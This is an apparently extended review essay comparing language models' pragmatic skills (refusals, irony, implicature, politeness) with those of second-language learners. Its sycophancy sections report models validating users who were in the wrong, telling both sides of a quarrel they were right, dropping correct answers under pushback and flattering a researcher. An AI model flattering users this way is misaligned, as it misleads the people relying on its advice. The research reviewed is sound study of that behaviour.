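The arguments and the research on learners suggest what a model trained only on text should do well and badly. The view would gain support from a weakness that persists as the amount of text grows but shrinks once training includes people's reactions. Failures in a finished assistant would be weaker evidence and not enough to confirm the view, because preference training can cause problems of its own, such as long-winded replies.

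Such a model should do well at two things, which the view that text is enough also predicts:

1. Stating norms. People write a great deal about broken norms, so the model should know that cancelling an hour before dinner is rude.
2. Understanding common indirect wordings. "My sister is visiting this weekend" follows a familiar pattern, and Taguchi's students in Japan learned to understand such refusals without living abroad.

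It should be weak at seven others:

3. Choosing the strategy that fits the relationship. The model should know many ways to decline, but choose one that suits a typical colleague, because only this colleague's reactions show how they take a joke or an excuse.
4. Keeping a reply short enough. Nobody interrupts the model or looks bored during pretraining, so it should tend to give three excuses where people answering the same prompt would give one.
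5. Delaying and softening a refusal over several turns. It should put the thanks, regret and excuse into one polished message instead of hesitating and letting the colleague guess.
6. Checking understanding. It should often guess when it ought to ask, or ask where people usually do and not where it is missing something.
7. Knowing when to stay silent. Text records what people said far more often than what they decided not to say.
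8. Reading sanctions. It should recognise an open rebuke but miss a curt answer, a change of subject or a message that gets no reply.
9. Picking up local rules. In a group with unusual norms, it should fall back on what is normal elsewhere or copy members' personal habits along with the rules they enforce.

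## The view that language learners are the wrong comparison

The nine predictions rely partly on research about language learners, so their reliability depends on how well learners compare with models. A third view holds that the two differ too much for the comparison to be useful. On this view, many of a model's social faults come from how developers train it after pretraining, not from having learned through text.

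### How a model differs from a pupil

Classroom learners carry over habits from a first language, as Japanese learners of English do when they refuse. A model usually trains on many languages at once, so it has no single first language or culture to draw habits from. It may still have a default culture, since three of four models gave answers closest to American norms when researchers named no society. But that default probably reflects the most common text in the training data rather than a first language.

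Pupils also learn from textbook dialogues, while a model has read vast amounts of unscripted conversation between native speakers. So it should make fewer of the errors that Shimizu's learners picked up from textbooks.

Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, a role with no close human equivalent. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a friend giving advice about a quarrel might consider how it affects everyone involved. A model lacks a friend's ties to the other people. According to research reviewed in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025), users know they are talking to a machine but often respond to its human-like qualities.

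Developers train many language models partly by rewarding the replies that people prefer, and no language course teaches pupils this way. If this training causes a model's faults, studies of classroom learners can't predict them. The most closely studied fault that it may cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Measuring flattery

Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues wanted to include personal advice, which often has no correct answer. They defined social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, explains that protecting positive face can lead a model to give undeserved praise, and protecting negative face can lead it to leave mistakes uncorrected.

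Cheng and colleagues put 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models and compared the replies with ones that people had written. GPT-4o judged each reply, and its verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The score for each kind of sycophancy is

(1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the model's reply to request i is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, hᵢ is defined the same way for the human reply, and n is the number of requests. A score of zero means the model is sycophantic as often as people are.

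| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoiding direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of them posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted comments did. In one example, a user asks whether it is wrong to pretend to a girlfriend to be unemployed. GPT-4o answers that it isn't, because the user seems to want to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contributions".

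The forum is a harsh standard, because it exists to judge people and mostly reflects Western, especially American, norms. A friend would probably be gentler. A model might also disagree with Reddit about what is wrong without flattering anyone. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they had done nothing wrong in 48% of the conflicts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, and Llama-3-8B in 68%.

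This is better evidence of flattery than the comparison with Reddit, because a model with any consistent norms should usually favour one side. But the models are no longer current. For a short course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang ran the same test on DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and found less of this behaviour.

Cheng also led a study in *Science*. The Decoder reports that people in that study endorsed a user's actions 39% of the time, while the 11 models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often.

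### How ratings can produce flattery

Even a slight taste for agreement among raters could have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training). In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply y to a prompt x as follows:

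p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, training with β = 1 raises the share of agreement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. But if the model almost never agreed before training, the same training would add little agreement.

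Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies received a higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

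Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake, but the preference is usually slight. In three collections of rated replies to requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies also avoided direct guidance more often (58% versus 54%), which suggests that ratings can encourage hedging, since hedging rarely offends anyone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

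The same process could make replies longer. If raters pick the longer of two replies slightly more often because it looks more thorough, training will favour length as well. Raters judge a finished reply, so they can't interrupt as a listener could. Shapira and colleagues studied only agreement, so the point about length is an inference from their theory.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In three collections of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

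For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of more agreeable replies was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries, so raters there slightly preferred less agreeable replies. Whether ratings favor flattery therefore depends on who gives them and what the developers ask.

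Flattery can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Models before and after preference training

Finished assistants can't show which stage of training caused a fault. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage. The table gives the average percentage of their replies that were sycophantic on four of the ELEPHANT measures.

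| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores had risen 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then added 4 points for OLMo 3 and slightly lowered the other two scores. Validation and indirectness rose sharply during fine-tuning, but the models already accepted users' framing very often after pretraining.

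Yang and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users' opinions and whether they abandon correct answers. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

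To find out which data might be responsible, the researchers located a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. This evidence is indirect, because activating the pattern doesn't prove that a dataset taught the behaviour.

These results count against preference training as the main cause, at least in small models. But they don't fully rule out its influence, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The smaller models may have learned the preferences of the larger models' raters from those examples.

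Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected after the model had answered.

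After pretraining alone, every model deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking. The researchers compared the effects of ten pairs of claims in each family before and after the later training, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

The results were different when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Most pretrained models kept their answer, but every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version did. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and weakened with preference training, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage.

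Simply counting changed answers can hide these effects. Yao and colleagues measured a model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The model switches answers only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Later training made the leads much larger, so a single claim in the prompt changed fewer answers even when it had as much influence as before. The tests were narrow. The main experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests asked for short answers to factual questions. A model that abandons a fact under pressure may not abandon an excuse when a colleague says to bring the sister along.

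### Faults learned from examples and ratings

On this evidence, training a model to be an assistant causes much of its flattery, although preference training may not be the main step responsible. That supports the view that language learners are the wrong comparison, because they never go through that training. But models already accept a user's premise and defer to claims in the prompt after pretraining alone, so they can pick up these habits from ordinary text.

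Supervised fine-tuning also resembles classroom teaching, because the model learns to copy chosen examples much as pupils copy the model answers in a textbook. Shimizu's learners rejected too many compliments because their textbooks recommended it, and a model may overuse sympathy for the same reason. The comparison with learners may therefore work better for this stage than for pretraining.

Supporters of learning by taking part can also explain the effect of ratings. A rater judges one reply and never finds out what happens when the user acts on it, whereas a friend who gave the same advice might hear about the consequences for weeks. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people became less likely to take responsibility and apologise after a model validated their actions. Some of that harm falls on someone who never sees the conversation, so a rating of the reply is unlikely to reflect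 it.

This reply is persuasive, but it changes the subject of the comparison. The original argument was that text lacks the reactions a learner needs. Ratings are reactions, and the complaint is now that they come too early and from the wrong people. Neither more text nor more ratings of the same kind would fix that.

### Whose conduct should be the standard

Researchers on language learning have argued for years about whether learners should have to sound like native speakers. The usual study design goes back to 1972, when the linguist Larry Selinker proposed comparing what learners say in their first language, what they say in the new one, and what native speakers of the new language say. Differences from the native speakers showed where learners could still develop.

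Barron lists several objections to using native speakers as the standard for learners. Adults may be unable to reach that standard, even if they want to. Native speakers make allowances for learners, so an unusual phrase may do no harm. Learners can also use their outsider status to their advantage, or choose to remain different. And since two people build a conversation together, a learner may need to depart from native norms for the conversation to succeed.

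Most of these objections are about human abilities and choices and don't obviously apply to models. The point about building a conversation together does apply, because people may speak differently to a chatbot than to a colleague. A reply that would be rude or overfamiliar between colleagues may be appropriate from a chatbot.

Some linguists go further and propose separate standards for AI. Gvoždiak argues that theories descended from Grice's make assumptions about human speakers that don't suit a system built on prediction. He prefers probabilistic theories, such as the Rational Speech Act framework, which describes conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other's likely choices. He also objects that research treating a model as a substitute for a person neglects how people change their behaviour when they talk to machines.

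Vasilescu (2025) proposes in *The Pragmatic Competence of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT has a distinct "machine-bound" competence and that a new field, trans-pragmatics, should study conversations between people and chatbots. On this account, competence belongs to the exchange rather than to either party. Vasilescu bases this partly on what ChatGPT wrote about its own abilities when she questioned it. But she reports that it always agreed with her interpretations and flattered her, so its self-descriptions are weak support for the theory.

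Separate standards make most sense when the model speaks for itself. ELEPHANT's test of both sides is a possible example. A model passes as long as it does not tell both parties to a quarrel that they are right, so nobody has to decide how a human would have answered. Cheng and colleagues leave open when a model *should* validate someone, and a useful standard would have to settle that.

Human norms still apply when the model writes on somebody's behalf. If the new employee sends a refusal that a chatbot drafted, the colleague will read it as the employee's own and judge it by those norms. Most of the nine predictions concern this kind of task, so they remain relevant despite the call for separate standards.

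### What a fair test would need

Ordinary language models learn their languages together, so they can't be used to test whether learning a second language affects a model as it affects people. In *Dango*, researchers in Japan (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model first on Japanese and then on English.

Keeping English out of the first stage was difficult because the original Japanese web text contained so much of it. A model trained on all of that text scored 92% on a test of English grammar, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers removed lines with more than four English words in a row, along with other heavily English text, and discarded about 30% of the documents. They kept short phrases and brand names because people in Japan see those too. After this filtering, Dango scored about 65%.

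GPT-5.2 wrote the roughly 9,900 textbook-like English lessons. Each explained an English word in Japanese and gave an example sentence, a translation and notes on usage. Matta and colleagues compared the English of Dango and two other models with essays by Japanese learners, using a measure on which zero means an identical pattern of errors. Dango scored 0.011, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 0.030, and a model trained on several languages from the start scored 0.049. Like many Japanese learners, Dango made mistakes with articles, prepositions and tenses.

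This suggests that the order of learning can give a model something like a first language. The match isn't specific to Japanese, though, because Dango's pattern of errors was slightly closer to Korean learners' (0.009). The tasks also differed, since the models translated sentences and the learners wrote essays. More importantly, the researchers counted seven features of grammar and wording and left out speech acts, so Dango may make a Japanese learner's grammatical errors, such as "I went to library", without refusing an invitation the way a Japanese learner would.

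A fair test of the comparison would add refusals. Researchers could take three copies of one Japanese model and train the first on textbook lessons, the second on the same amount of unscripted English conversation, and the third through practice with a partner who reacts. Each copy would then refuse people of different status, both in writing and in conversations of several turns. The copies would need similar levels of grammar before this step, because unequal proficiency made Takahashi and Beebe's comparison of learners in Japan and the United States hard to interpret.

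Selinker's three sets of data would be easier to collect from models than from people. Barron notes that many early studies took their first-language examples from people other than the learners. Researchers could compare a model's English refusals with its Japanese ones, and both with those of native speakers.

They would also have to keep assistant habits out of the lessons. An AI assistant wrote Dango's lessons, and Dango had learned to follow instructions in Japanese before it saw them. It would help to have people write the lessons and to test each copy before and after any training as an assistant.

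If the copy trained on conversations refused in a more Japanese way than the copy trained on lessons, better text would explain at least part of the difference between classroom and immersed learners. Ordinary models have read plenty of conversation, so they should then have little of the classroom learners' problem. If reading conversations made no difference but practice with a partner did, the comparison with learners would look much stronger. If the model made more excuses only after it was trained as an assistant, that would suggest a cause that no classroom learner shares.

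## Do models make classroom learners' mistakes?

Until somebody trains matched copies of one model, we can compare models with learners only by looking at the mistakes that existing models make. Learners often miss irony, misjudge how polite to be, and refuse too bluntly or at too much length. Researchers have tested models on all of these, though usually not with the tests that learners took. Even a matching mistake is weak evidence of a shared cause, because native speakers also struggle with some of these things, and some of a model's habits come from how developers trained it.

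### Recognising an indirect no

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell if an indirect answer meant yes or no. In one item, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. Each model was given two versions of the exchange, one ending with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes", and passed if it assigned the first a higher probability. Probabilities weren't available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to answer yes or no. Across 600 items, people averaged 86%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

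| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining only | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B, pretraining only | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere 52B, after instruction tuning | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 scored 86.5%, matching people, when the examples also showed how to reason towards an answer. In one item that models kept getting wrong, somebody asks if there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which means there is a bus. GPT-4 got this item wrong with all six wordings of the prompt when the examples didn't include reasoning, but got it right with five of them when they did.

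The low scores after pretraining do not show that models need more than text. The two Cohere models differ only in instruction tuning, which trains a model on written instructions paired with good replies, so the ten-point gain with five examples came mostly from more text, not from taking part in conversations. Some of the early shortfall also had little to do with understanding implied meaning. When Ruis and colleagues put random answers in the examples, the two models they checked did no worse, which suggests that the examples mainly showed models what form the answer should take.

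Training on conversations did not help either. BlenderBot, which its developers had trained further on dialogue, scored 53%, though it may have been too small a model to benefit.

Both people and models did worse when an answer depended on the situation. "Some" nearly always implies "not all", but a hearer will take "I've gotta get up early" as declining a nightcap only if they know that late drinking and early rising don't mix. The newcomer's remark about the visiting sister is of the same kind. Taguchi's students in Japan learned in class to understand such refusals, and models learned to do so within a few years of this test.

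### Irony and mock politeness

Bouton's learners still found irony hard after four and a half years in the United States, though they had mastered every other kind of implicature he tested. Ruis and colleagues took their exchanges from *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue* (2019), which covers several of the same kinds, including irony, indirect criticism and replies like "Is the Pope Catholic?", but they did not report a separate score for irony.

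In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of language use and compared the answers with those of 374 people. In one question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options include the ironic meaning, the literal one, and a remark about the air conditioning.

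The largest models did almost as well as people on some kinds of question. They did worst on irony, jokes and flouted maxims, as when someone answers an awkward question by praising the coffee. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning. Hu and colleagues point out that in all three, the speaker does something the listener doesn't expect. They also suggest why models might learn some kinds better than others from text. After somebody in a story says it's cold, another character may close the window, which shows what the remark meant. Stories rarely explain an ironic remark, although they may mention that the speaker was angry.

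Small models still had this weakness in 2025. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested open models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The scores below are for three models, each tested with a plain prompt and a prompt based on Grice's theory.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt based on Grice |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 55%, 47%, 40% | 73%, 70%, 55% |
| Indirect speech | 80%, 78%, 78% | 85%, 76%, 90% |
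| White lies | 78%, 77%, 82% | 76%, 66%, 72% |

Irony was the hardest of the five kinds tested for all three models, but a short lesson in the prompt raised their scores by 15 to 23 points. Bouton thought irony would be harder to teach than formulas like the pope question. These models apparently already had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it without instructions. The lesson also made all three worse at explaining white lies.

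Larger models do better. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's interpretations closely followed people's for all three classes of implicature in its written prompts, including remarks that express feelings. In *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2024), however, five open models were generally worse at writing a fitting reply to a non-literal remark than at picking out its meaning.

Some recent models still have trouble with mock politeness, a close relative of irony. It means being rude in polite words, as when a friend arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and is told that it's a great honour for the place to receive such a busy man. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, to sort 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock polite. With only basic instructions, the models got between 72% and 86% right.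 When given both definitions and examples, they all got between 83% and 88%.

Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2. It recognised open rudeness reliably, but when given no definitions it often mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness. The study had no human comparison group, and some of its labels are debatable. One of its examples of mock politeness is an interviewer saying "That's great" after an actor agrees that he would play an ugly character. A perfect score on such items would be hard to interpret.

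Irony is hard for both Bouton's learners and the older and smaller models, but we can't conclude much from this about learning from text. Bouton's learners had lived among Americans for years, so trouble with irony isn't limited to classroom learners. Hu and colleagues also found that the larger models tended to misunderstand the same ironic remarks that people did. Irony may be difficult for anyone who has to work out what a speaker thinks from a few words.

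### Reading too much into a question

The models Hu and colleagues tested erred by being too literal, but recent models also make the opposite mistake. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions whose meaning depends on the situation. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter playing a video game. GPT-4o wrote the situations and the possible meanings, and the researchers kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people chose the same meaning.

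On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 chose that meaning 67% of the time, compared with 88% for the average person. This was the highest score of any model in the main results, although the paper's introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o. Arai and Ren picked some of the 400 items because models and people disagreed about them, so these figures exaggerate the difference. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

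The errors are more informative than the scores. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage. In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request to turn the music up looks sheepish while asking the child to turn it down. A model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music, while people thought the parent just wanted less noise.

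Arai and Ren conclude that people interpret a speaker charitably unless they have reason not to, and that models give too much weight to single details. Learners in Bouton's tests made a different mistake, which was to miss understated criticism. The models' error is closer to the one in Rai and colleagues' study, where models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. Both errors may occur because quarrels appear in text more often than goodwill does, but this explanation is untested.

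GPT-4o may also have contributed to the problem by writing the situations. People who wrote situations for the same questions chose more predictable ones, while GPT-4o more often included pointed details, such as a mocking tone. A model that has learned to treat every detail in a written scene as significant would do well with fiction but badly with everyday scenes, such as siblings carrying groceries.

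### Recorded conversation

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared written examples with real conversation. The researchers collected 271 implicatures and asked people and models whether each implied statement was true. The models included GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before it answered. The last column below gives the highest score among the leading models.

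| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all", from phone calls | 100% | 100% |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Two-line exchanges from earlier tests | 91% | 81% |
| Longer extracts from phone calls | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence that the models inferred the meaning from the speaker's words. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also scored 100% without seeing those words, because they already considered the "not all" statements likely. On the longer extracts, every leading model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance. The implied statement was always the correct answer, so these models mostly rejected it. They were too cautious here rather than too quick to find hidden meanings.

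The human and model scores are not strictly comparable. People rated each statement from 1 to 7, and a statement counted as understood if its average rating was higher than those people's usual rating. The usual rating took in many statements that a later remark had undermined. A model passed only if it rated the statement more likely true than false. An unsure answer could therefore pass for people where it would fail for a model. Some of the extracts are also open to doubt. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the inference counted as correct is that they play golf near their home.

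The researchers then added a remark that cancelled the implicature. For example, the newcomer might say that the visiting sister has plans on Friday, which would leave the evening free. Models had to accept the implied statement at first and then judge it less likely. On the phone calls, people did this for 72% of the items and the best model for 40%. GPT-5.4 did so for 32%, although its judgment stayed the same 96% of the time when the added remark was irrelevant.

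A low score here partly reflects the earlier failure, because a model that never accepted the statement couldn't pass. In the two-line exchanges, which models had understood better from the start, the best score rose to 76%, compared with 90% for people. Still, models that do well on dialogues written for a test are evidently less reliable with real conversation. The same may be true of Taguchi's classroom learners, whose listening test also used dialogues written for the purpose.

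How a test is scored can matter as much as what it contains. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, found that models were about as accurate as people when asked directly about implicatures, but less accurate when scored by the probability the models assigned to a piece of text. This loosely resembles Holtgraves's finding that second-language learners could identify a speech act when asked but didn't register it automatically. Lombardi and Lenci, in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, add that people vary a great deal in how they interpret implicatures, so a test with one correct answer can misrepresent both people and models.

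### Hedged praise

Models have a different problem when they produce polite language. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, began with an experiment that Yoon and colleagues had run with people in 2020. In one example, someone gives a presentation and asks an expert how it was. Zero to three hearts show the expert's true opinion. The expert wants to be informative, kind, or both, and chooses from eight answers that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

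People who wanted to be both honest and kind about a bad performance favoured "It wasn't terrible", and so did the better models. Zhao and Hawkins used a rank correlation to compare how often models and people chose each answer. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 0.17.

The researchers also tested some models before and after their training as assistants. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66 after pretraining and 0.73 in its final version, while Qwen2.5 72B went from 0.65 to 0.66. Most of this skill therefore came from pretraining, as we would expect if text is enough. However, developers sometimes mix instruction data into the end of pretraining.

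The models were less flexible than people. They usually chose one answer for a situation, while people spread their choices over several. They also sometimes kept softening bad news when the expert's only aim was to be accurate.

In the second experiment, 156 people wrote their own replies to the same situations, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's reply 66% of the time. The models also adapted better to the speaker's aim. Judges shown one reply written for the stated aim and another written for a different aim picked the right one 75% of the time when models wrote them and 66% when people did.

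Zhao and Hawkins then classified the politeness strategies in all 1,248 replies. Both people and models used more positive politeness, such as compliments, as the performance got better. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, but the models kept using it even for work they were supposed to love. The difference was most noticeable when the aim was to be informative.

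These two results can both be true because the 66% comes from choices between two replies at a time, while the excess of hedging shows up only across hundreds of replies. If a pianist named Maya has played superbly, one reply might be "Awesome, loved it!" and the other "That was excellent, Maya, and I might even say the ending was the strongest part." A judge could easily prefer the second because it is more specific and uses her name, without minding or noticing "I might even say".

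The data support this explanation. The mix of strategies in the replies that judges preferred did not differ significantly from the mix in those they rejected, so hedging decided few comparisons. The judges also had not performed themselves. Maya might wonder what the hedge meant, and if every compliment came with one, she might start to doubt them all. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that judges sometimes ignored the hearts and the stated aim and chose whichever reply sounded nicer.

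The hedging resembles a mistake that learners make. Mandy's Japanese classes had stressed the polite form, and she sounded distant to her host mother when warmth was called for. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that developers' efforts to make models harmless taught them to avoid imposing. If so, the models overapply what they were taught, as Mandy did. But the cause is uncertain, because the researchers did not test the free replies of models that had not yet had assistant training.

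But not all learners make this mistake. Many of the Japanese learners of English in Yamanaka's review were too direct. Models also differ in how polite they are by default. When Zhao and Hawkins gave the expert no aim in the eight-option task, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when the aim was to be informative, while Llama 3.3 70B came closest to balancing honesty and kindness.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may hedge less. Lee and Cook (2024), in *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, also tested an older model, so their results may not hold for current ones either. They gave ChatGPT 144 discourse completion tasks requiring apologies, requests and refusals. The tasks varied how well the two people knew each other, who had more power, and how large the imposition was. ChatGPT adjusted to the situation, writing more when the people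 were close or the imposition was greater. Human raters found its apologies less appropriate and less polite than its requests and refusals. The apologies were also much shorter and used fewer strategies.

Godwin-Jones (2024), in *Generative AI, Pragmatics, and Authenticity in Second Language Learning*, reviews other early studies and concludes that models know linguistic forms better than they know when to use them. In the terms used for learners, their pragmalinguistic knowledge is stronger than their sociopragmatic knowledge. Models can have trouble even with the forms in languages other than English. One study in the review found that ChatGPT struggled with Korean honorifics, which depend on the rank of the people involved. Takamiya gave a similar reason for the difficulties of people learning Japanese.

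### Refusing a harmful request

Evidence on newer models comes from refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The requests covered 14 types of harm, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. The models refused or otherwise failed to comply 77% of the time.

The researchers coded the replies in three layers. The first records whether the model did what the user asked. The second records the reason, if any, it gave for not doing so: inability, the developer's policy, or ethics. The third records whether the refusal was explicit and what accompanied it, such as an apology, a hedge or an alternative.

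To see how the coding works, suppose the newcomer gives the colleague an ordinary refusal: "I'd love to, but my sister is visiting this weekend, so I don't think I can make it. I'm sorry! Could we have lunch next week instead?"

| Feature | In the newcomer's refusal | In the models' refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Inability: the sister's visit | Ethics 70%, none 23%, policy 6%, inability 1% |
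| Directness | Explicit: "can make it", negated | Explicit 90% |
| Hedge | "I don't think" | 0% |
| Explanation before the refusal | The sister comes first | 3% |
| Agreement with the other person's wishes | "I'd love to" | Rare |
| Apology | "I'm sorry!" | Little or none in about half of the models |
| Offer of an alternative | Lunch next week | 55% |

The categories are an imperfect fit because Li and colleagues designed them for chatbots and define inability as a technical limit or a lack of human experience. Even so, the table shows that the newcomer blames circumstances, which protects the colleague's face, whereas the models mostly refuse on the grounds that the request is wrong, which attacks the user's face. Besides the 55% of refusals that offered to help with something else, 39% provided a safer alternative, such as general information.

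Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed completely on the first two layers. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. Its labels matched theirs well for explicitness, apologies and hedges, but less well for suggestions that the user do something morally better. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 such suggestions the researchers had identified. The finding that models refuse firmly and without hedging is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how often they moralise.

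Models did adapt to the topic, showing the most sympathy and the least disapproval when a request concerned suicide or self-harm. Even then, about 40% of refusals described the request or its purpose as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance, which calls for a non-judgmental attitude towards people who are often already ashamed. Some expressions of concern also implied an accusation. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 urged the user to see a mental health professional about thoughts of harming others.

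### Declining an invitation

These refusals look like those of the weakest learners in Wu and Roever's role plays, who said no without delaying or softening it, but the causes are probably very different. Those learners softened their refusals more as their Chinese improved. OpenAI and Anthropic models became far more capable between early 2024 and early 2026, yet the share of their refusals that included an apology fell from over 90% to 0–4%. A loss of ability can't plausibly explain such a rapid change. Li and colleagues leave open whether developers intended it or whether it was a side effect of training for something else.

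Bluntness may also be right when a model refuses a harmful request. Somebody who asks for help with a crime has less claim to be spared embarrassment than somebody who offers dinner. A hedge or an apology could suggest that the model might give in if the user asks again. The newcomer has good reasons to be vague about declining dinner, but a model should be clear that it won't help with a weapon. A false excuse about a visiting sister may spare a colleague's feelings, but few developers would want a model to invent one.

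The few tests of ordinary refusals had different results. Lee and Cook's raters found no significant difference between ChatGPT's refusals and its requests. In Chen, Li and Ye's study, an early version of ChatGPT refused mainly by giving reasons, as the students did. Both tests are old and used written answers, which learners too can polish more easily than spoken ones.

Still, even these early models softened everyday refusals, so they had learned the tact that seems to be missing when a model bluntly refuses a harmful request. It would be worth testing a current model on both a refusal drafted for the newcomer and a harmful request. If it softened the drafted refusal but refused the harmful request curtly, the curtness would clearly come from its training as an assistant. If both refusals were curt, that training might have changed how it refuses in general.

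### Saying too much

Some language learners explain too much, and a model that nobody interrupts might be expected to do the same. Godwin-Jones cites two studies in which ChatGPT's output was often wordy and repetitive, and others in which it was too polite and formal. The first two studies match the prediction about length, at least for early models.

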